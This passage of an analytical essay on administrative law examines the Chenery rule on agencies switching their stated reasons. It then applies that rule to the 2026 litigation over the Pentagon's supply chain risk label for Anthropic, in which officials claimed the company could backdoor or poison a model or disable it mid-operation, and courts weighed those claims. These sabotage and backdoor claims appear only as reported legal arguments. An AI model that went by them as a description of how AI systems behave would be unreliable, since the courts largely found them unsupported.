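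An AI regulator can have the same problem. Suppose it tells developers that it will restrict a model only for failing a published security test, hoping they will spend heavily to pass it. Once a developer has spent the money, the regulator may find it convenient to restrict the model on some other ground. Developers who expect this will spend less on the test, because passing it protects them less. The regulator then gets less security than if it could not change its grounds.

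The *Chenery* rule solves only part of this problem. An agency that loses in court can issue a new order on a new ground, so the rule makes switching slower and more visible but doesn't prevent it. A complete ban on new grounds would go too far, because models change quickly and nobody can list every danger in advance. The economists' argument is a better case for making switches burdensome than for banning them. A regulator would then switch only when it had learned something important.

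### The cost of trying again

Critics reply that the rule often makes agencies rewrite their reasons without changing their decisions. In the original case, the SEC rewrote its rationale and, in the Supreme Court's words, "reached the same result". In *Chenery Revisited* (1969), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly examined how widely courts had applied the rule and concluded that they were applying three separate principles. He had hoped to find a guide that would settle every case, but wrote that "the grail has eluded me", as quoted in *Chenery unmasked*, an article by the law professor Richard Murphy.

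Murphy thinks the Supreme Court was wrong to make the rule absolute, because relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible. He quotes Judge Patricia Wald, who said that if she relaxed any part of the duty to give reasons, it would be the ban on new explanations from government lawyers. Under the ban, a court must ignore an explanation that "may be a winner" even when everyone knows the agency would be happy with it.

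At the 1998 debate, Chris Wright, the FCC's top lawyer and so an interested party, said that many late reasons have an innocent explanation. Companies often hire new lawyers for an appeal, and the new lawyers make the company's argument more clearly. When the agency's lawyer answers the clearer argument, the answer looks like an afterthought. Levin, though he defended the rule, suggested that courts could let an agency's lawyer show that a poorly expressed reason had been part of the agency's thinking all along. English judges already allow something like this.

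In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, attacks legal procedure much more broadly. He argues that lawyers exaggerate how much procedure does to make agencies legitimate or keep special interests from controlling them. Strict review slows the government down, which helps whoever has the most to lose from government action. In AI safety that will often be the developer, which can afford to sue, while the people an unsafe model might harm are unlikely to be in court. Bagley also calls the habit of automatically cancelling flawed decisions "wasteful and unnecessary".

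In *The Procedure Fetish*, a Notice & Comment blog post about the article, Bagley wrote that his main target was his friends on the left. "Abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have since embraced his argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Bagley conceded that 2019 was an awkward time to make it, because liberals were using administrative law to resist the Trump administration, but answered that administrative law would outlast Trump. However, a company that an agency has shut out of its market for a bad reason may not survive until the next election.

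Bagley's argument about remedies is more persuasive than his argument about reasons. By remanding without vacatur, a court can reject a late reason and still protect the public from the model, though the company bears the burden of the delay.

### Decisions made in a hurry or in secret

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that judges often expect more explanation than a sensible agency can give. In their example, the Secretary of the Interior had to decide whether to list a lizard as threatened without reliable data on how many were left. A strict judge could have rejected either answer as unsupported. They write that agencies in this position will be tempted into "a charade" of bogus reasons for preferring one option.

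An agency that studies a danger for longer will usually understand it better, but people may die in the meantime. One kind of mistake can also do more harm than the other. If the government wrongly leaves a species off the endangered species list, the species may die out, whereas officials can reverse a needless listing, though it costs money. An agency may therefore reasonably act against a danger it thinks is unlikely. The same reasoning could justify delaying the release of an AI model that anyone could copy, since nobody could recall the copies.

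Gersen and Vermeule also describe tacit expertise, which is knowledge that experts have but cannot easily put into words. An experienced security tester may sense that a model is dangerous without being able to say exactly why. If judges demand a reason, the tester's agency will give one that is easy to state but reflects its actual thinking less accurately, and that reason is more likely to fail when someone checks it.

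Gersen and Vermeule propose requiring only that an agency act for some reason, and the need to decide before the evidence was in would count. They think the Supreme Court already does roughly this. Agencies won 59 of the 64 challenges to their reasoning that the Court decided on the merits from its 1982 term onward. The cases that reach the Court are not typical, and Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge that agencies did somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit. They also accept that stated reasons help judges catch improper motives, because a judge can compare what the agency did with what it said.

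Their argument is against requiring a complete explanation, and it does not show that officials should be free to replace one reason with another. It suggests a kind of reason that would still hold later. On March 3 the agency could have written that its testers had found a dangerous flaw in one model, that checking other models would take six weeks, and that it was not willing to wait. The researchers' discovery in April would not contradict any of this, though the agency would still have to explain why it did nothing about the competitors once it knew.

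Secrecy is a different problem, because officials may know their reason but be unable to publish it. A detailed account of a security flaw can teach people to exploit it, and an account of how the government learned of a plot to steal a model could expose an informant. But officials can still record their reason in a classified memo. A memo dated March 3, which a judge could read in private, would commit the agency to its reason as firmly as a public order would. Officials can therefore make a dated record even when secrecy justifies limiting who sees the reason or haste justifies keeping it short.

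The hardest case is an official who publishes one reason to hide another. Suppose the agency acted on an informant's report that spies had stolen the model, but cited the security flaw as a cover story. The order is then a pretext, even if the motive was good. When researchers find the flaw in the competitors' models too, the agency can neither defend its public reason nor reveal the real one. It would have done better to say from the start that part of its reason was classified. Dishonest officials could say that too, and the public could not check it, but at least honest officials would not have given a false explanation.

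### Policy choices that look like technical findings

Sometimes an official's first reason fails because it was never the whole reason. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) argues that environmental agencies exaggerate what science has shown to avoid responsibility for their policy choices. Even *The Reverse Science Charade* (Conrad, 2003), a reply by a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, accepts that Wagner is right in many cases.

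Wagner's argument rests on questions that sound scientific but that scientists cannot answer by experiment, which the physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-science". Suppose an agency wants to know how much formaldehyde in drinking water would give one person in a million cancer. Researchers can give large doses to mice and count the tumors, but officials must decide whether benign tumors count. They must also estimate the effect of small doses from the effect of large ones, and several mathematical models fit the same data. For the sweetener saccharin, the estimated risk ranged from one death per billion people exposed to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the model. Next they must decide how much more sensitive people are than mice, and many agencies cautiously assume that people are a hundred times as sensitive. Scientists can help with other steps, such as estimating how much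 water people drink, so the policy choices are mixed in with scientific findings and outsiders rarely notice them.

Agency officials do not always do this on purpose. Wagner describes managers who hand the whole problem to agency scientists because the statute seems to call for a scientific answer. Some of the scientists search for one indefinitely, while others fill the gaps with their own values and present the result as science. By 1987 agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards that Congress wanted them to base on science.

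The March order could hide similar choices. Testers can count how often the trick produces working code, but someone has to decide whether code that works only against a practice target counts as dangerous. Someone also has to estimate how many real attacks would follow from a given success rate in the laboratory, which is much like estimating the effect of small doses from large ones. Testers cannot check that estimate by letting volunteers attack a hospital, just as researchers may not poison people to measure the effect. Officials also have to decide how much extra risk is too much, which no test can settle.

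If the order says only that "testing found a serious flaw", readers will assume that the testers answered all these questions. When the same test gives the same result for five other models in April, the agency has to explain what else it had in mind. Perhaps officials had honestly decided to be stricter with companies that refuse testing, since nobody can check their safeguards. If they had written this down in March, the company could have disputed it as a policy, but when they first mention it in May, it looks like an excuse.

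AI evaluations differ from Wagner's cases in two ways. Outsiders with access to a model can often repeat a test quickly, whereas directly ruling out a one-in-a-million cancer risk by experiment would take about six million rodents. An agency that hides a policy choice behind an AI test is therefore more likely to be exposed. Officials also have less need to hide the choice if they can cite national security, because judges may then defer to them without much evidence. Wagner's cases show how AI officials could run a science charade, but they come from environmental rules and do not show that any AI official has done so.

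Gersen and Vermeule would prevent these charades by having judges demand less justification, so that agencies have no need to invent reasons. Wagner instead wants agencies to separate the science from the policy, and courts to check that they have done so accurately. Wagner's remedy suits AI enforcement better, because a company cannot answer a policy choice that it does not know about. But Gersen and Vermeule are right that judges should accept "we chose to be cautious" as a reason when an agency says so openly.

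### Deference to expertise that officials used

*Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, a 2026 Just Security essay, proposes that judges look at what kind of decision officials made, whatever label they gave it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted the essay. The proposal is meant to reconcile the travel restrictions case, in which the Supreme Court deferred to the President on security, with the census case, in which it rejected a contrived reason.

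A judge would defer substantially to an operational judgment, such as which software the government uses in its own military systems. If the government imposed a legal sanction, the judge would ask whether the stated security reason justified so severe a penalty and whether the record supported that reason. If an agency stopped using the invented case's model on its own computers, it would probably win. If it cited security in ordering the company to withdraw the model from the market, it would have to show that the order was proportionate to the flaw.

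The main objection is that judges know too little about security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about security clearances, the Supreme Court noted that courts have been reluctant to intrude on such decisions. Justice Thomas wrote in the census case that political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith. The reply in Just Security is that a judge need not decide how dangerous something is to notice that the government's own documents contradict its explanation.

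That reply works when the documents are available and the contradiction is plain. It works less well when the evidence is secret or when officials acted too quickly to leave many documents. Operational judgments and sanctions also overlap. A military that sincerely fears sabotage may want its contractors, too, to stop using a supplier, which both protects the military and punishes the supplier. The essay's main example comes from a trial judge's preliminary findings against the government, so its facts favor the proposal.

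### An invented example of how trust should change

Outsiders can usually see that an agency has changed its reason, but not the documents or the motives, and they have to decide how much less to trust the agency. The numbers below are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions to restrict AI models, of which 700 are honest and 300 rest on a pretext. An outsider who knows only this should be 70 percent confident that any one decision was made in good faith. Suppose also that officials later change their stated reasons for 15 percent of all honest decisions, citing evidence that appeared after the decision for 12 percent and nothing new for 3 percent. They change their reasons for 60 percent of all pretextual ones, citing new evidence for 6 percent and nothing new for 54 percent.

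| What the agency did later | Honest decisions | Pretextual decisions | Chance of good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed grounds, with new evidence | 84 | 18 | 82% |
| Changed grounds, without new evidence | 21 | 162 | 11% |
| Changed grounds, either way | 105 | 180 | 37% |
| Kept its original ground | 595 | 120 | 83% |

The last column gives the share of decisions in each row that were honest. Across all changes of grounds, that share is 105 out of 285, or about 37 percent, so an outsider who knows only that the reason changed should go from thinking the agency was probably honest to thinking it probably was not. But if the agency points to new evidence, the share is 84 out of 102, or about 82 percent, which is higher than the original 70 percent and almost as high as if the agency had kept its first reason. Without new evidence, it is 21 out of 183, or about 11 percent.

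The drop to 11 percent depends mostly on the assumption that officials with a pretext are 18 times as likely as honest ones to change grounds without new evidence. Under that assumption, even an outsider's initial confidence of 90 percent would fall to 33 percent. But the drop is smaller if honest officials often leave out reasons because they are rushed or bound by secrecy. If honest officials changed grounds without new evidence 20 percent of the time instead of 3, confidence would fall from 70 percent to only about 46.

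The rise to 82 percent is more fragile, because it assumes that honest officials cite new evidence twice as often as dishonest ones. Officials who learn that new evidence restores trust will look for it. If the share of pretextual decisions in which officials cite new evidence rose from 6 to 12 percent, citing it would leave confidence at 70 percent. If the share rose to 26 percent, confidence would fall to about 52 percent.

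Nobody has measured these rates for AI enforcement, and people may not react as the arithmetic implies. The example also treats every decision as either honest or pretextual, which leaves out officials who were both worried about the flaw and angry about the chief executive's speech.

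## The court record on the Pentagon's supply chain risk label for Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed Pentagon decisions made within the same few days and disagreed about the reasons for them. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in Northern California ruled that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel decision made on the same date under another statute. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech.

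*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the sequence of events. Judge Lin worked mostly from documents that the government had compiled and certified, and she noted which facts neither side disputed. But she was explaining why the government lost, and the D.C. Circuit described some of the same events quite differently.

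### From a contract dispute to a designation

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and strike a target without a human decision.

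In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. From December 4 to March 4 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He made the same argument publicly in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February.

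On February 24 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and never suggested that its models were insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

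Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, and that the decision was final.

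On Monday, March 2, the first business day after February 27, Michael finished a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the letter announcing the designation the same day.

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic sued over both on March 9. Its challenge to the designation under Section 3252 of Title 10, a 2010 law on military computer systems, went to Lin. Challenges under Section 4713 of Title 41, a 2018 law covering federal agencies generally, go straight to the D.C. Circuit. According to its brief in that court (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic did not receive the formal Section 4713 determination until March 19.

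The documents in the Pentagon's file that predate the ultimatum are mainly emails between Amodei and Michael, Amodei's essay and interview, and press coverage of the dispute. Every document the government offered to support the designation dates from March 2 or later, except a contractor's report of February 26, which Lin found did not help the government. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for a year and a half but produced no earlier document raising the concern, though officials may have discussed the risk without writing it down.

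### How the reasons changed

Michael's memo, the only analysis behind the Section 3252 designation, contains several reasons for it. He wrote that by insisting on limits stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the software might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". A lesser technical concern was that the company could introduce hidden weaknesses through an unapproved modification. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had become increasingly hostile through the press.

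After Anthropic sued, Michael filed two declarations in court. In the March 17 declaration, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that this was impossible because, once the Pentagon installs a model, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and the model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. In the March 24 declaration, Michael dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

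When both sides asked Lin to decide the case without a trial, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to Claude "is not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might commit "model poisoning" by secretly corrupting a new version before delivery. They had no evidence that it had tried to, so they relied on the argument that Anthropic's hostility in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views meant the Pentagon could no longer trust it to keep its models sound.

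| Reason | Where officials first gave it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use amount to a veto | Hegseth's February 27 post and the March 2 memo | Lin rejected it under Section 3252; the D.C. Circuit accepted a version of it under Section 4713 |
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation | March 2 memo | Gone by the March 24 declaration |
| Anthropic could corrupt a new version | March 2 memo, as a lesser point | Became the main technical argument |
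| Public criticism made Anthropic untrustworthy | March 2 memo | Became the only reason peculiar to Anthropic, in Lin's view |
| Amodei's leaked note to staff | March 17 declaration | Lin found no sign that officials knew of it on March 3 |
| Ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor | Reply brief at summary judgment | Lin pointed out that the memo did not mention it |

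The March 2 memo already included the worry about a corrupted version, so the government did not simply swap one reason for another. When the main technical claim turned out to be wrong, its lawyers gave more weight to a minor one. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court can consider a reason the agency gave at the time, however minor. But Hegseth signed after receiving a memo that warned of software failing in the middle of a battle. He might not have signed if the only concern had been the remote chance of a corrupted update, which his own testers would examine first.

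Parts of the declarations elaborated on earlier claims. In the memo, Michael had accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that at a December 4 meeting the company had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He had also written that Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. He later said this was a comment by one unnamed executive to a software vendor. These details are consistent with the original reasons but make them seem less serious. Anthropic had offered a way around its limits, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that operation. Still, a commander could reasonably think that having to call a supplier during a battle is much the same as giving it a veto.

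The leaked note is different because it gave the government a new fact. In it, Amodei accused the Pentagon and the rival developer OpenAI of telling "straight up lies" about their agreement with each other. The news site The Information published the note on March 4, but the designation is dated March 3. The note might have justified a new decision about whether to trust Anthropic, but Hegseth could not have relied on it for the first one.

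### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

Lin began with the wording of the statute. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at hidden acts such as hacking and counterfeit parts, and noted that the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government replied that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way, and that the Pentagon has special expertise in predicting such risks. Lin was willing to give the government the greatest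 deference, but she still wanted some articulable reason to suspect sabotage and found none.

The statute also requires the Secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and to tell committees of Congress which measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth stated that there were none, and he sent six identical letters to the committees. Neither the letters nor the rest of the file discusses any alternative. One obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude under its ordinary purchasing rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government's lawyers answered in their last brief that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor. Lin observed that the memo did not mention this concern and that the regulations already seemed to deal with subcontractors.

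The Pentagon also broke its own regulations, which call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He said reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job of assessing AI suppliers, though nobody had changed the regulation. The government argued that such mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin thought better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

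The Pentagon gave Anthropic no notice before it acted. Lin held that constitutional due process entitled the company to hear the case against it and respond first, unless there was real urgency. The government had misunderstood what Anthropic could do to an installed model, and the company could easily have corrected the mistake. A few days' notice would probably have kept the shut-off claim out of the official reasons.

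Lin relied on the census case to assess pretext and looked at the evidence as a whole. Hegseth had announced the result on Friday, and Michael wrote the supporting analysis on the next business day. The government compared this to the second attempt to end the program that made migrants wait in Mexico, where the Supreme Court accepted that the secretary had wanted that result from the start. But that department had spent six weeks on its second decision, and Lin saw no comparable period of reconsideration here. She counted the shifting justifications as further evidence of pretext, comparing the March 17 and March 24 declarations. She reasoned that if officials had believed there was an obvious risk of a supplier shutting off software in wartime, that risk would have stayed at the center of the government's case.

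The government later added the declarations to the administrative record to give "a fuller explanation" of its reasoning at the time, which courts allow. Lin compared them with the memo, rather than striking them as post hoc rationalizations, and found contradictions. She also accepted a declaration from Anthropic's head of public sector business for background on technology that the Pentagon's file did not explain. She admitted the "very close" email, which was also outside the record, under the exception for bad faith, but said she would have reached the same result without it.

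The late arguments also weakened the government's defense against the free speech claim. Once Anthropic had shown that its criticism was a substantial motive for the designation, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the designation anyway. Its lawyers said that it would have, because the contract terms alone created the risk. But in another filing they had said that the Pentagon feared secret tampering "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the terms, which undercut the lawyers' claim that the dispute was only about a contract.

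The government no longer defended some parts of the February 27 announcements. It conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant it literally. It also asked her to remand without vacating the decision. She refused because the errors were substantive and the government had shown no harm from five months under her injunction. She contrasted the case with that of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit left that label in place because it found only procedural faults.

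Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and did not order it to use Claude. Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his powers. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, won on one claim because Anthropic had not shown that they had made final decisions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, but argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful uses of it. On this view, a commander's doubt about whether the software will do its job is a risk even without any suspicion of sabotage.

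### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had signaled its view early. On April 8, the same three judges who would later decide the case refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while they considered it, but agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche welcomed the order. He wrote in a post, reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026), that the government's position from the start was that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems.

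On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. He noted that Anthropic admits it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that those refusals had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also wrote that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

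Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile conduct and that "manipulate" should be read in the same sense. Katsas instead relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. Under this reading, a company that trains its model to decline some requests, and controls what it will do, fits the definition even without ill will, because the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association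 for computer and communications companies, had joined a brief for Anthropic and criticizes the ruling, but its account quotes the opinion at length.

Officials' motives came up under the First Amendment, where Anthropic had to show that its speech caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed to the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it contracts. Amodei's January essay brought no punishment either, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused in late February to grant access for every lawful purpose. Katsas thought Hegseth's insults in the February 27 post were a poor basis for judging whether his action was lawful. Apart from its "flourishes", he wrote, the post was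 about that refusal.

The majority had little need for Michael's later explanations. The Pentagon's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the opinion by the small news site Bot Mutiny. The majority accepted one of the reasons in Michael's March 2 memo, that Anthropic's limits made Claude unreliable for lawful military work. Both sides had documented this reason more fully than any other, in months of emails and drafts, and it did not depend on a disputed claim about what Anthropic could do to an installed model.

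Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the statute alone. She read it as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", which would not describe a supplier that states its terms openly. She added that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would immediately become a risk, however honest it was about them. Because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not decide whether it punished speech.

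### Why the two courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. The older law, Section 3252, uses the words "an adversary" and "subvert", while the newer one, Section 4713, uses "any person" and "manipulate". Lin could be right that an open contract dispute falls outside Section 3252 while Katsas is right that it falls within Section 4713. If so, Hegseth had a workable legal basis for excluding Claude from his department's systems from the start, and weakened his position by also invoking Section 3252. That law required officials to describe Anthropic as a possible saboteur, and most of the claims they later gave up or rewrote were about sabotage.

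The two courts also ruled on different decisions. Lin reviewed a permanent ban across the federal government and an order that military contractors cut all ties. Neither is easy to explain as a response to a contract term for military software. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to explain that way. When it heard argument on May 19, the government had not yet abandoned its claims about installed models, or at least not so plainly. The government's main summary judgment brief in California cites news from June, so it was written after that argument.

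The judges described even the overlapping evidence differently. Katsas thought Claude's refusals of government requests showed that the Pentagon could not depend on it. The refusals Lin discussed occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas described the question about the overseas operation as a dispute that left the Pentagon uncertain, while Lin described it as a remark that Anthropic's chief executive had already cleared up.

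The courts' different approaches to deference widened the gap between them. Katsas held that courts owe "more deference" to the Pentagon when it assesses national security, and at the May hearing he and Rao doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Under that approach, a few facts that could worry a sensible official are enough. Lin also said she was deferring, but she first asked whether the officials had acted as if they believed what they wrote.

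The rulings conflict on motive, and differences between the statutes do not resolve the conflict. Both judges relied on the order of events, which cannot show whether officials punished Anthropic for refusing the contract term or for criticizing the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal and its best-known criticism appeared in the same document, Amodei's public statement of February 26, and the punishment came the next day. The ultimatum supports the government's account, because Hegseth had promised on February 24 to act if Anthropic refused the term, and he did not say he would spare a company that refused quietly. Lin replied that nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

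The March 4 email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act are weaker evidence of pretext than they first appear, because they undercut only some of the stated reasons. An official who feared that Anthropic would plant a hidden flaw in military software would be unlikely to send it a friendly contract draft two days after recording that fear, or propose to compel it to supply more. But an official whose real complaint was the restrictions would do both, since a signed contract would remove them. On this reading, officials exaggerated the sabotage claims but sincerely objected to a veto. Katsas's explanation fits this evidence well, but the government's lawyers had made it harder to adopt by saying in California that the fear of tampering did not depend on the contract.

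Katsas went further than the documents support when he found no causal connection between speech and punishment. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's statements to the press among the factors that had raised the risk. The majority could have held, more consistently with the memo, that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic for its refusal alone. The court record shows what officials wrote and when, and it proves that they considered the company's public criticism. How much that criticism influenced Hegseth has to be inferred from a few posts, a memo by his subordinate and an undisputed account of one meeting, and two careful judges drew opposite inferences from them.

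### Other companies and the appeals

The evidence about other companies is thinner and comes mostly from interested parties. Anthropic told Lin that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears about the government's actions. It said one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work. It estimated that if the ban stood, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from military contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government responded with news reports of Anthropic's growth between April and June. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. Her reasoning is fair, but the injunction also meant that nobody could observe the full ban's effects.

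Trade associations told Lin that their members faced canceled contracts and feared, in her summary, similar treatment "without any prior findings or process". Those members sell to the government and have a stake in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers. Employees of AI companies also wrote that the government's actions would discourage experts from publicly debating the technology's dangers. These filings show that companies and researchers said they were afraid, but the court file has no before-and-after survey or sales figures to show whether competitors softened their own limits on military use or spoke less freely. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That is cautious legal advice, and contractors may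 not have followed it.

The D.C. Circuit's decision kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain under Section 4713. Lin had thrown out the Section 3252 designation and held that a permanent injunction against the wider ban was justified. Civilian agencies could therefore buy Claude again, but contractors using it on Pentagon work still had to consider the Section 4713 exclusion.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. The panel had found no due process problem with the notice because the Pentagon told the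 company promptly afterward and then let it respond. Section 4713 allows the Secretary to delay notice when he finds an urgent national security interest.

Commentators on the website Lawfare have mostly focused on the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. A new ruling on the meaning of "manipulate" could settle the case without anyone deciding why Hegseth acted.

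In California, the government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August decision too. If it does, the Ninth Circuit will have to decide how far a judge may fault officials for changing their explanation between March 17 and March 24, after they had announced their decision on February 27.

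## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon had to show two courts its documents about the supply chain label. Far fewer documents are available about the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Reporters saw several letters, officials posted on social media, and one official testified in Congress, but most of the explanations came from anonymous sources. These accounts can establish who said what and when, but not what intelligence agencies told the White House, and nearly everyone quoted had a position to defend.

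### Eighteen days in June

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary review of powerful new models, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access before a release. The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design the review, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic released its models a week after the order.

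On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the two models have similar technical foundations, but that Fable 5 has extra safeguards on topics such as hacking and biology. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that officials knew of the release and did not object.

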